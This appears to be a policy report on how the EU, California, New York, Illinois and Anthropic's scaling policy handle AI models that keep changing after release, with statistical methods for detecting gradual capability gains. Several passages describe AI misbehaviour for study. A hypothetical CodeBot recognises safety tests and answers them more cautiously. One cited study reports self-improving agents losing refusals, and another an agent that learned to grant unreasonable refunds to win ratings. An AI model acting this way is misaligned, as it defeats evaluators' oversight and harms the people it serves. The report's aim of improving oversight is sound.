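N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's maximum speed and U the share of that speed actually used. For an H100, a widely used AI chip, the annex assumes 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% use. At that rate, one H100 performs about 5.3 × 10^18 operations in three hours. The Illinois-led experiment, in which a model improved by editing its own weights, needed roughly that much hardware and time. Even if the law counted every operation, such a session would add about half a millionth of the EU's threshold.

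A model's total training compute can also rise much faster than its capability. A developer could update a chatbot daily for two years to make its tone more pleasant, and pass 10^26 operations without making it better at anything that worries regulators. Further training can also make a model worse, as happened when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Thresholds as a first filter

These problems weaken the case for using a compute total to measure progress, but a law can still use it to choose which models to examine. Erben and colleagues recommend setting thresholds that pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. Training compute suits this because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider, such as a cloud company, may be able to check it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so the burden falls mainly on companies with large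 budgets. Erben and colleagues know of no other measure that does as well on all these counts.

The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. A benchmark score is closer to what regulators care about, but nobody knows it until the model exists, and ARC-AGI-3 showed how much it can depend on the harness. Counting users would pick out popular products, which are not always the most capable. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach for now, partly because smaller companies can calculate it.

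A training-compute threshold works well as a filter for the systems most likely to concern a regulator. A developer that adds memory or live learning to a leading model usually starts above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's duties already apply even if the gains aren't counted. The threshold works less well for a model that starts below it. An enhancement worth a fivefold increase in compute would make a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25, but the model's compute total would barely rise.

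Small updates could also be harder to verify than a large run. A pre-training run occupies many chips for weeks, which a cloud company can observe. Daily updates may share chips with customer traffic, so an outsider would find it harder to tell how much of the work was training.

The European Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include how autonomous the model is, how many users it has and which tools it can use. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model that became far more capable through its scaffold could therefore come under the EU's stricter duties, even if its weights had not changed since release.

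But the Commission first has to notice the improvement. Until it adopts further criteria, providers have to notify it only on the basis of compute, either the model's own total or the one-third test for modifiers. If a model at 9 × 10^24 operations doubles its score with better notes, its provider doesn't have to notify the Commission. SB 53's definition of a frontier model doesn't offer a similar way to include models based on capability, so in California a model below 10^26 operations stays outside the definition however good it becomes.

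The table applies these rules to the main ways a released system can improve. The one-third test concerns companies that modify someone else's model.

| Route | EU total for a provider's own model | EU one-third test | California, and probably New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning or live updates | Counts, including after release on the Commission's reading | Counts, but the text does not settle whether to sum the updates | Counts if the same developer trained the model; unclear for others |
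| Training on self-generated data | Training counts, and so does generating data that is not public | Training counts; generation counts only if the original model has systemic risk | Training counts; the text does not mention generation |
| Separate adapters for customers | Probably counts towards each customer's version if the provider is the modifier | Probably counts towards each version if the customer is the modifier | Counts if the developer applies them; unclear for customers |
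| Weights that adjust while the model is in use | Probably counts, though the recital suggests otherwise | Unclear | Unclear whether "the developer applies" the change |
| Direct edits to weights without training | Probably counts, but adds very little | Probably counts, but adds very little | Counts only as a "material" modification |
| Memory, notes and skills | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
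| New tools or a better scaffold | Adds nothing, but can support designation | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |

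## When does a changed model have to be assessed again?

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, and other rules determine whether a developer has to assess a covered model again after changing it. Some of these rules require a new assessment when the developer releases a version that differs enough from the old one, so a developer that makes only small changes may never trigger them. Others require a new assessment on fixed dates, however small the changes are.

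Suppose a large company releases a model in January 2028 and replaces it with a slightly better version every Monday for a year, always under the same name. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which puts it above the thresholds in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. On a test of hacking skills it scores 40 points at release and gains a quarter of a point each week. Nobody at the company thinks any single update is significant, but after 52 updates the score is 53.

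### What counts as a substantial modification?

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it first releases a frontier model, and again whenever it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The new report has to appear before the modified version or at the same time. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

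SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and the law sets no minimum standard for that decision. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not need a framework, so they do not have to state their test in writing.

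Suppose the company's framework treats a gain of five points on the hacking test as substantial. Whether the company has to publish another report then depends on which earlier version it uses for comparison. If it compares each version with the previous week's, the gain is always 0.25 points and it never has to publish one. If it compares each version with the one in its last report, the gain reaches five points in week 20 and again in week 40, so it has to publish two more reports.

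A reference version is the last fully assessed version of a system, against which a developer compares later ones. Here, it is the version in the last report. SB 53's phrase "an existing frontier model" could mean either the reference version or last week's model. The reference version better fits the purpose of the report, because readers want to know about the model now in use. But the law lets the company choose its own test, and an official who objected to a week-by-week comparison would find little in the law's text to support the objection.

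SB 53 defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party, for example for use or modification. The company in the example arguably does this every Monday, when it gives customers a new checkpoint. But CodeBot, the invented assistant that learned continuously, with its weights changing after each user's response, went on sale only once. By the time its developer noticed a substantial change, customers would already be using the changed model, so the developer could not publish a report before they did.

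It is also unclear whether giving a model better notes or tools counts as modifying it. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could be broad enough to include a memory store. But its definition of deployment mentions combining a model with "other software", which suggests that the surrounding software is separate from the model. The narrower reading is probably better. Under it, the company could add a library of hacking skills without publishing a new report, even though *SkillsBench* found that a single skill can greatly improve a model's results on a security task.

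Even a substantial modification does not automatically lead to new tests. The transparency report summarizes assessments the company carried out under its own framework, so the framework also determines how much the company tests. The law does require the framework to explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model. A company could carry out that review by rereading January's results and concluding that they still apply.

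SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. By December, the January report would describe the model poorly, but the prohibition exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The report was accurate when the company published it, so this rule is unlikely to make the company correct it.

New York's law has the same trigger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, also leaves "substantially modified" undefined and refers to the developer's framework. It is slightly stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own framework.

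New York may find it easier than California to settle what "substantially modified" means. The act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps use that power to require comparison with a reference version. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to three definitions each year, but "substantially modified" is not one of them. The legislature could still define it in a new law.

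### SB 1047 and changes by any means

California's legislature had considered a much broader approach in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood that June, defines a "post-training modification" as changing a covered model's capabilities "by any means". The examples include fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools or data, removing safeguards and building it into other software, so a library of hacking skills would clearly have counted.

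Under this version of the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model. A copy with less fine-tuning, or with other kinds of modification, was a "covered model derivative". If the company in the example uses 2 × 10^23 operations for each weekly update, a year of updates comes to

52 × (2 × 10^23) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

which is about a third of the amount needed for a new covered model. Every Monday's version would therefore have been a derivative, even if the company had to add all the updates together.

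The bill would have covered even small updates. It prohibited a developer from releasing a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The company would have needed some basis for judging each Monday's version, even if no one thought the update was significant.

The amount of testing this required is less certain. Before releasing a model or a derivative, the developer had to assess whether "the covered model" was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm. A cautious company would have assessed every derivative, but another might have argued that "the covered model" meant the original, so January's assessment was enough. Either way, the bill required the company to certify compliance every year for as long as the model or its derivatives remained in use.

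The definition was also very wide. Connecting a model to a weather service might have counted as modifying it under the bill, even though the connection would not make the model any better at hacking. If every change like this required a full assessment, developers would spend much of their time testing harmless products. The committee considered the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. That limited the number of companies affected, but each one could still make hundreds of changes a year.

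### The EU's continuing duties

The European Commission reads the AI Act as requiring providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, not only at release. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they should do this, and providers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle".

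According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a provider runs fairly light evaluations at suitable trigger points, from early development until after release. Before putting the model on the market, it fully assesses the model, comparing each systemic risk with risk tiers set in advance. Afterwards it monitors the model in use. It also has to assess systemic risk again before updating its Model Report, where it explains the model's risks and safeguards.

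According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires its comprehensive process whenever a provider makes a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model or making "a significant update of an existing one". "Significant" creates much the same difficulty as "substantially" in California. If the company considers each Monday's update alone, it may conclude that none calls for the full process.

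The lighter evaluations make that conclusion harder to defend. If the company sets a trigger point at the end of every month, it has to test the model on that date, whatever it thinks of the latest update. By the end of June the model would score about 46.5, compared with 40 in the original assessment. The company would have its own evidence that the model had changed, even though no engineer had approved a large change.

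The risk tiers help for a similar reason. Suppose a model enters a higher tier when it scores 50 on the hacking test. The model in the example reaches that score in week 40 and enters the tier, just as it would if one large update had added all ten points. A rule based on the size of the latest update would miss the gradual gain, but a fixed threshold applies however many updates it took to reach it. The tiers only work if the developer keeps testing, since no one can see the score from the outside.

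Cursor checks each new version of Composer, which shows that light tests can keep up with fast updates. But those tests only measure whether Composer has become worse at its job. An evaluator concerned with systemic risk would also need to know whether an update had made the model more capable of something dangerous.

The code's signatories also recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. This matters for a model like CodeBot, which became better at attacking software and refused fewer requests. A test of hacking skill would not detect the drop in refusals. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu likewise describes duties to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's lifecycle.

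The safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, so it doesn't cover a company that only builds a better scaffold around another developer's model. However, the chapter's principle of contextual assessment requires the model's own provider to consider how people use the model when assessing its risks.

### Duties that fall on fixed dates

State laws also set deadlines that do not depend on the size of a change. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Internal use matters because a company's own staff may work with a model for months before customers see it. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports in writing. New York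 has the same three-month default, but its state office has to agree to any other schedule.

At the default interval, the company in the example would send California four summaries a year. Each could describe a noticeably different model, since the hacking score rises by 3.25 points every 13 weeks. However, the duty covers only risks from the company's own use of the model, not from customers' use. It also requires a summary of "any assessment", so the company must report the assessments it has made but is not clearly required to make new ones. The framework has to describe how the company assesses internal risk, so when a changed model must be reassessed depends on the company's own rules.

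SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them. They could help officials follow a gradual change, but a customer or outside researcher would still have only the January transparency report.

Large frontier developers also have to review their frameworks at least once a year. A company could use the review to check whether its test for substantial modification still makes sense. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the review only covers the document, so the company can complete it without testing the model.

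Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the signed act. It uses California's definition of a frontier model and, like California's law, leaves the phrase "substantially modified" undefined.

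Under the engrossed bill, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

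The auditor checks the company's compliance and does not assess the model itself. If the company's framework compares each version with the reference version, the auditor could find that the company should have published new reports in weeks 20 and 40. If the framework compares each version only with the previous week's, the auditor could find that the company had followed its rules, although the model had gained 13 points since the last report. In that second case, the bill would not call for the auditor to recommend a better comparison, because it ties recommendations to deviations from the law's requirements and the company would not have deviated from any.

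The same three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours under New York's law and the Illinois bill. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. These reports can reveal a dangerous change that no scheduled review has found. But several of the other kinds count only once death, injury or other serious harm has occurred, so incident reports are a poor substitute for testing a model as it improves.

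### Anthropic's calendar rule

Company policies can be more specific than the laws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a rule designed for gradual improvement. The company would first make a preliminary assessment of whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had assessed comprehensively. If it was, Anthropic would assess it comprehensively too. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary unless the officer responsible for the policy ordered it.

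A model could count as notably more capable in either of two ways. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. Effective compute is closely related to compute-equivalent gain, but also takes account of improvements in algorithms. If a tenfold increase in compute would add 20 points to the hacking score, a fourfold increase would add

20 × log10(4) ≈ 12 points

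The model in the example would pass this mark in week 49.

The other trigger was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic counted better prompts and agent scaffolds among these improvements, so the rule covered gains that add nothing to training compute. It used calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate their combined effect. Under this part of the rule, the example model would need a comprehensive assessment after about 26 weeks, when its score would be 46.5, without anyone having to decide whether a particular update was significant.

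A comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to identify the likely ways someone could misuse the model, test it for the relevant skills, and try to draw out its full abilities with resources a realistic attacker might have. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results would improve, through further training and better techniques, before the next round of tests. The policy therefore allowed for some improvement between assessments, although it described these forecasts as informal. It said testing and the decision that followed should ideally finish within about a month.

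People disagreed about how firm the six-month rule was. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that Anthropic promised only to make its preliminary checks "routinely" and would have preferred a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Someone replying for the company said the policy already contained that commitment. Version 2.2 does require a comprehensive assessment once six months of improvements have accumulated. But the critic had a point about timing, because "routinely" sets no deadline for the preliminary checks, and a company that checks late will also test late.

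Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent account by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The table compares the old rule with the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
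|---|---|---|
| Timed duty | Comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Capability trigger | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Public deployment of a "significantly more capable" model |
| Comparison | Last comprehensively assessed model | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Result | Internal Capability Report and a decision by senior managers | Published Risk Report, or a separate published analysis between reports |

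The new timed duty is stronger in some ways. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report, with redactions where needed, covering every publicly deployed model, however little it has changed. The report includes evaluations of the models' abilities and behaviour, a description of the safeguards and an overall judgment of risk. If Anthropic released the example model, at least one report covering it would normally appear within the first six months.

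Each report describes the models in use on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. With weekly updates, Anthropic might replace the model four times before the report comes out, and as many as 26 times before the next one. The policy also allows the company to analyse similar models together, and sets no maximum age for the test results in a report. The company could therefore group the June version with January's and rely mostly on the January tests, though it would have to justify the grouping.

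The capability trigger has become less precise. Version 3.4 doesn't attach a number to "significantly more capable", so Anthropic decides when to publish an analysis between Risk Reports. Small gains can still add up, because Anthropic compares a model with those that have published analyses, not with last week's checkpoint. But the comparison includes all of those models, even the company's strongest. If the example model started well behind that one, it could improve all year without meeting the trigger. That is reasonable when the two models have similar risks and safeguards, but less reassuring if they have different users or protections.

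Outside checks on these judgments are limited. Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust whose trustees can elect members of Anthropic's board, can also request a review. About once a year, another outside organization checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Like the Illinois audit, this check does not test whether the company's conclusions about a model were right.

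Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. State law can make similar promises binding. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, so if the framework included a comprehensive assessment every six months, missing one would break the law. Anthropic says its scaling policy may satisfy some legal requirements and that it will use separate documents where the law requires something else. Much of what state laws require for a model that changes every week will therefore depend on how each company words its documents, including how it defines a substantial modification.

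## How can gradual growth be measured against a limit?

In the example of weekly updates, each version scored exactly a quarter of a point more than the last. Real test scores also vary by chance. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different set of questions would give a slightly different result. When the gain from one version to the next is smaller than this variation, a developer can see it only by comparing versions that are further apart.

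### Comparing with a fixed version

Take a test of 200 questions and a model that answers about half of them correctly. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two versions contains the errors in both scores, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 5 points. Statisticians usually treat a difference as real only if it is about twice its standard error, which here means 10 points.

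Suppose each update adds one point to the model's true score. If the developer compares each version with the one before, the measured gain will exceed 10 points in about 4% of comparisons. The figure would be about 2% if the model had stopped improving, so an alarm would be only weak evidence that the model is improving. If the developer instead compares each version with a fixed reference version, the true gain reaches 10 points after ten updates, and the chance of an alarm is then 50%. After 15 updates it is about 84%.

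A longer test reduces the standard error. The company in the earlier example had to publish a new report after a gain of five points, and it would need about 800 questions for a gain of that size to be twice the standard error. It could also give both versions the same questions, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. If the two versions' results differ on only 10% of the 200 questions, the standard error falls from 5 points to about 2.2.

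*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to an agent that moves databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL and stores what it learns. The researchers tested the agent on the same frozen set of tasks at the start and after each batch of 50 stored experiences. For the first four batches, the gain over the starting version was too small to distinguish from chance. After the seventh, the gain was 0.012 over a starting score of 0.141, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.022. The first clear gain came after the fifth batch, when the agent also switched to a different strategy, so the growing store of experience may not explain the improvement.

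### The cumulative-sum test

A comparison with a fixed reference version still ignores all the scores in between. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses them. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, where inspectors want to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. It keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero and changes after each test:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − r − k)

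Here x_t is the score of version t and r is the score of the reference version. The slack, k, is the growth the developer is willing to ignore. The total, S, never falls below zero, so a run of poor early scores cannot offset later growth. The developer raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level, h.

The table follows a model that starts at 50 points and gains one point per update, with a slack of 2 points. It leaves out chance errors.

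| Update | Score | Score minus 52 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 54 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 56 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 15 |

If h is 15, the alarm comes at the seventh update. Lowering h to 8 would bring it forward to the sixth, but would also produce more false alarms. On the 200-question test, a model that never changed would set off a false alarm about once in 700 tests with h at 15, and about once in 70 with h at 8. A company that tests weekly would get one false alarm in 13 years with h at 15, or one every 16 months with h at 8. At the fastest pace Cursor has reported, more than 1,700 versions a year, it would get one about every five months with h at 15, or one every two weeks with h at 8. A developer who tracks ten abilities can expect roughly ten times as many false alarms.

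CUSUM is most useful when growth is slow. If the model gains a quarter of a point per update, the running total reaches 15 at the 19th update, after a gain of 4.75 points. A simple comparison with a precisely measured reference score would need a gain of about 7 points, which takes 28 updates, and it would still raise a false alarm about once in 40 tests.

These figures assume that the developer draws fresh questions each time and knows the reference version's true score. If the measured reference score were three points too low by chance, the running total would keep growing even if the model had not changed. It is therefore worth testing the reference version much more thoroughly than any later one.

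### Which earlier version to use

A fixed reference version is not always the best comparison. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration was considering how makers of medical software could update their products without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated several approval rules for a program that diagnoses a disease in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). An update passed if it was better at either identifying sick patients or clearing healthy ones, and at most five points worse at the other.

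In one simulation, each update made the program 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every two updates therefore left the program 1.25 points worse on both. When the rule compared each update with the last approved version, the updates kept passing, and the final program was significantly worse than the original on both measures. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Rules that compared each update with all previously approved versions kept it under control.

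In another simulation, the program improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, ten rounds at a time. This time, comparing only with the original version gave the worst results, because an improved program could lose much of its progress and still beat the original. Developers therefore need different comparisons for dangerous growth and for a loss of safeguards. A developer can measure growth in hacking skill from a fixed starting point. But if a model's refusals of harmful requests improved for a year and then declined, the developer would notice the decline sooner by comparing with the best earlier version.

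The checkpoint that an update is compared against can change the result. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to software that plans a car's movements, the researchers found that some of their verdicts reversed when they changed only that checkpoint.

A single score can also hide changes that cancel out. A model that refuses ten more harmless requests and ten fewer harmful ones has the same refusal rate as before. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing systems built on language models, proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes:

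D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it or refusing it. In the example, D would count all 20 changed requests. D would not detect a change in the content of an answer, so the framework pairs it with a separate check of correctness. D compares consecutive versions, so a developer who wanted to detect slow change would also need to calculate it against the reference version.

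### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

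The success rate doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one was better at this task. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would arise about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

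AISI also had evidence from a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one never finished. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a test that combines both attacks gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual standard of 0.05. The average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the older checkpoint on the first attack, would be a more sensitive measure than the number of finishes, because counting finishes treats an attempt that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2.

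AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the confusion this caused. The April version of Mythos Preview was much stronger than the early checkpoint but had the same name. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was a reasonable view of the early checkpoint. Neither source attributes the difference between the versions to learning from customers.

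The 37% figure is also not evidence that nothing had changed. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If a rule set a limit at 50%, nobody could tell from this result whether the model was above or below it. A developer who has to stay below a limit therefore needs either many more attempts or a wide safety margin.

The test also has to be hard enough to show growth. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower hacking tests every time, so those tasks couldn't show further improvement. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, partly to keep scores low enough to measure and partly to make models comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but if it raised the allowance between two checkpoints, it couldn't separate the model's improvement from the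 effect of the extra tokens.

### Measured changes in self-modifying agents

In another hypothetical scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post, CodeBot learns to recognize the formal questions and systematic probing typical of a safety test, and answers them more cautiously than ordinary requests. Its test scores would then stay flat, so comparing them would not reveal a problem. Barez suggests that evaluators could instead check whether the parts of the network responsible for refusals are still intact, but tools that can do this on a changing model don't exist yet.

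Researchers have measured some changes in agents that modify themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong without an attack. They tested two coding agents on 160 requests for malicious software, before and after the agents had learned from ordinary programming work. The first agent wrote strategy notes over three rounds of practice on 50 software problems. For the second, software revised the agent's sequence of steps over 20 rounds. The last column shows the results when the researchers added an instruction about judgment or safety.

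| Agent and measure | Before (%) | After (%) | After, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Notes: attacks that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Revised steps: requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Revised steps: attacks that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The first agent refused 159 of the 160 requests before it had notes and 87 afterwards, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The second agent's new procedure was to produce three answers and pick the best. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request could be the most harmful, though nothing in the procedure looked dangerous. The added instructions helped both agents, but neither returned to its original level.

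Two further experiments tracked the pace of change. Shao and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero method, in which a model trains on problems it sets itself, and tested the model every 10 steps over 200 training steps. Its safety declined gradually. In the other experiment, the results of a customer-service agent with a memory were stable for the first 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund in that interval, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. CUSUM suits the gradual decline. Comparing each test with the previous one would have been enough to reveal the collapse, but only after the agent had been giving away money for up to ten rounds. The researchers used only ten queries for each of these tests, so the exact timing is uncertain.

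Other results are smaller. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed an agent through more than 800 steps of learning on harmless web tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 52% to over 55%. The researchers rule out chance because the rate never returned to its starting level. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the agent kept its accumulated experience between tests, so the results were not independent. If each test used the full benchmark of 2,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, which makes a three-point rise borderline significant.

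A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show whether learning caused the change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by pairing each learning agent with an identical one that could not learn. The agents are personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records fill 89 files. In each of 48 sequences, the learning agent first does five ordinary tasks and can edit one part of itself while doing them (its instructions, memory procedures or skills). The researchers then switch learning off and give both agents five tasks that test safety, for example by checking whether the assistant shares private information with someone who doesn't need it.

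The learning agents completed more of these tasks than their non-learning partners in every combination of model and editable part except one. In every combination, they also committed safety failures that their partners did not. However, the researchers chose safety tasks that the non-learning agent had already passed, then revised them up to five times in search of failures by the learning agent. The results show that ordinary feedback can lead to unsafe behaviour later, but not how often it would.

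### Evaluating a trajectory

*SEABench* is close to what Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend for all systems that learn after release. They argue that evaluators should study a system's trajectory, the path its behaviour takes as it gains experience. Evaluators would find out which kinds of behaviour the system could develop and how likely each is, and forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

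For the first task, they propose sandboxes, closed environments where a system can learn for a long time without affecting anyone. Before releasing CodeBot, evaluators might run 100 copies through six months of simulated work. Some copies would receive a fixed series of requests, including hostile ones. Others would interact with simulated users who react to their answers, and still others would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning, test each copy's abilities and its tendency to refuse, and let it continue.

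Suspending learning during a test prevents the system from learning from the test itself. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that models may overfit to repeated tests, improving their scores without improving at what the tests measure. Even with learning suspended, a test can shape the model indirectly if the developer keeps the updates that score well and discards the others. *RADE* recommends using a fresh set of cases alongside the fixed one, which would help to reveal this overfitting.

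Evaluators would train a monitor on the sandbox records to forecast each system's growth. Each record contains a system's state at one moment, the experiences that followed and its later test results, so the monitor can learn to predict test results from a state and a set of experiences. It might estimate a 20% chance that one customer's CodeBot will pass 50 points on a hacking test within a month. Such forecasts are well calibrated if about a fifth of the copies given that estimate do pass 50 in that time. The developer could then pause learning in the copies most at risk before they reach the limit. This is still mostly a proposal. The working example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a single context window, not over months of stored notes or weight updates.

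They also describe two obstacles that could defeat the method. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences between two systems grow exponentially. If the gap between two copies of CodeBot doubled every week, measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only one week. Weather forecasters face this problem even though they understand the physics well. The customer-service agent that changed after one refund suggests how a small event could make two copies develop differently, though one case doesn't establish that the system was chaotic.

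The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. A hundred copies of CodeBot might all settle into harmless behaviour in the sandbox, but an unusual series of requests after release might push another copy towards a harmful state that none of them came near. Users could then keep it there by rewarding the behaviour they have come to expect. Testing can prove that either obstacle exists by finding a single example, but it can't rule either out, however many runs go well.

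Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody knows how common these problems are, and that evaluators can measure this by running sandboxes on the memory systems already in use. They also think developers can design systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, under which differences shrink over time. If the gap between two copies fell by 10% a week, only about 12% of it would remain after 20 weeks. But the rule also makes old experience fade, which customers may not want in an assistant meant to remember them. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, or build in a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer track the system.

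Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple end states, but they consider it too early to tell without experiments. They also concede that developers would adopt these designs voluntarily, and they leave open how to connect the designs to the law.

### When every user has a different system

Ideally, a company would test a system after every change. But AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network attack, and detecting a doubling in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes at least 40 attempts, which could use four billion tokens or more. A company that releases several checkpoints a day could hardly run such a test on each one. It could run a short test on every checkpoint and the longer one only when CUSUM raises an alarm.

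Giving each customer a separate copy multiplies the amount of testing needed. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which each of the 500 largest US companies has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and testing each with 200 questions would require 144 million answers a day. In its other scenario, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives, which would mean around three billion different systems.

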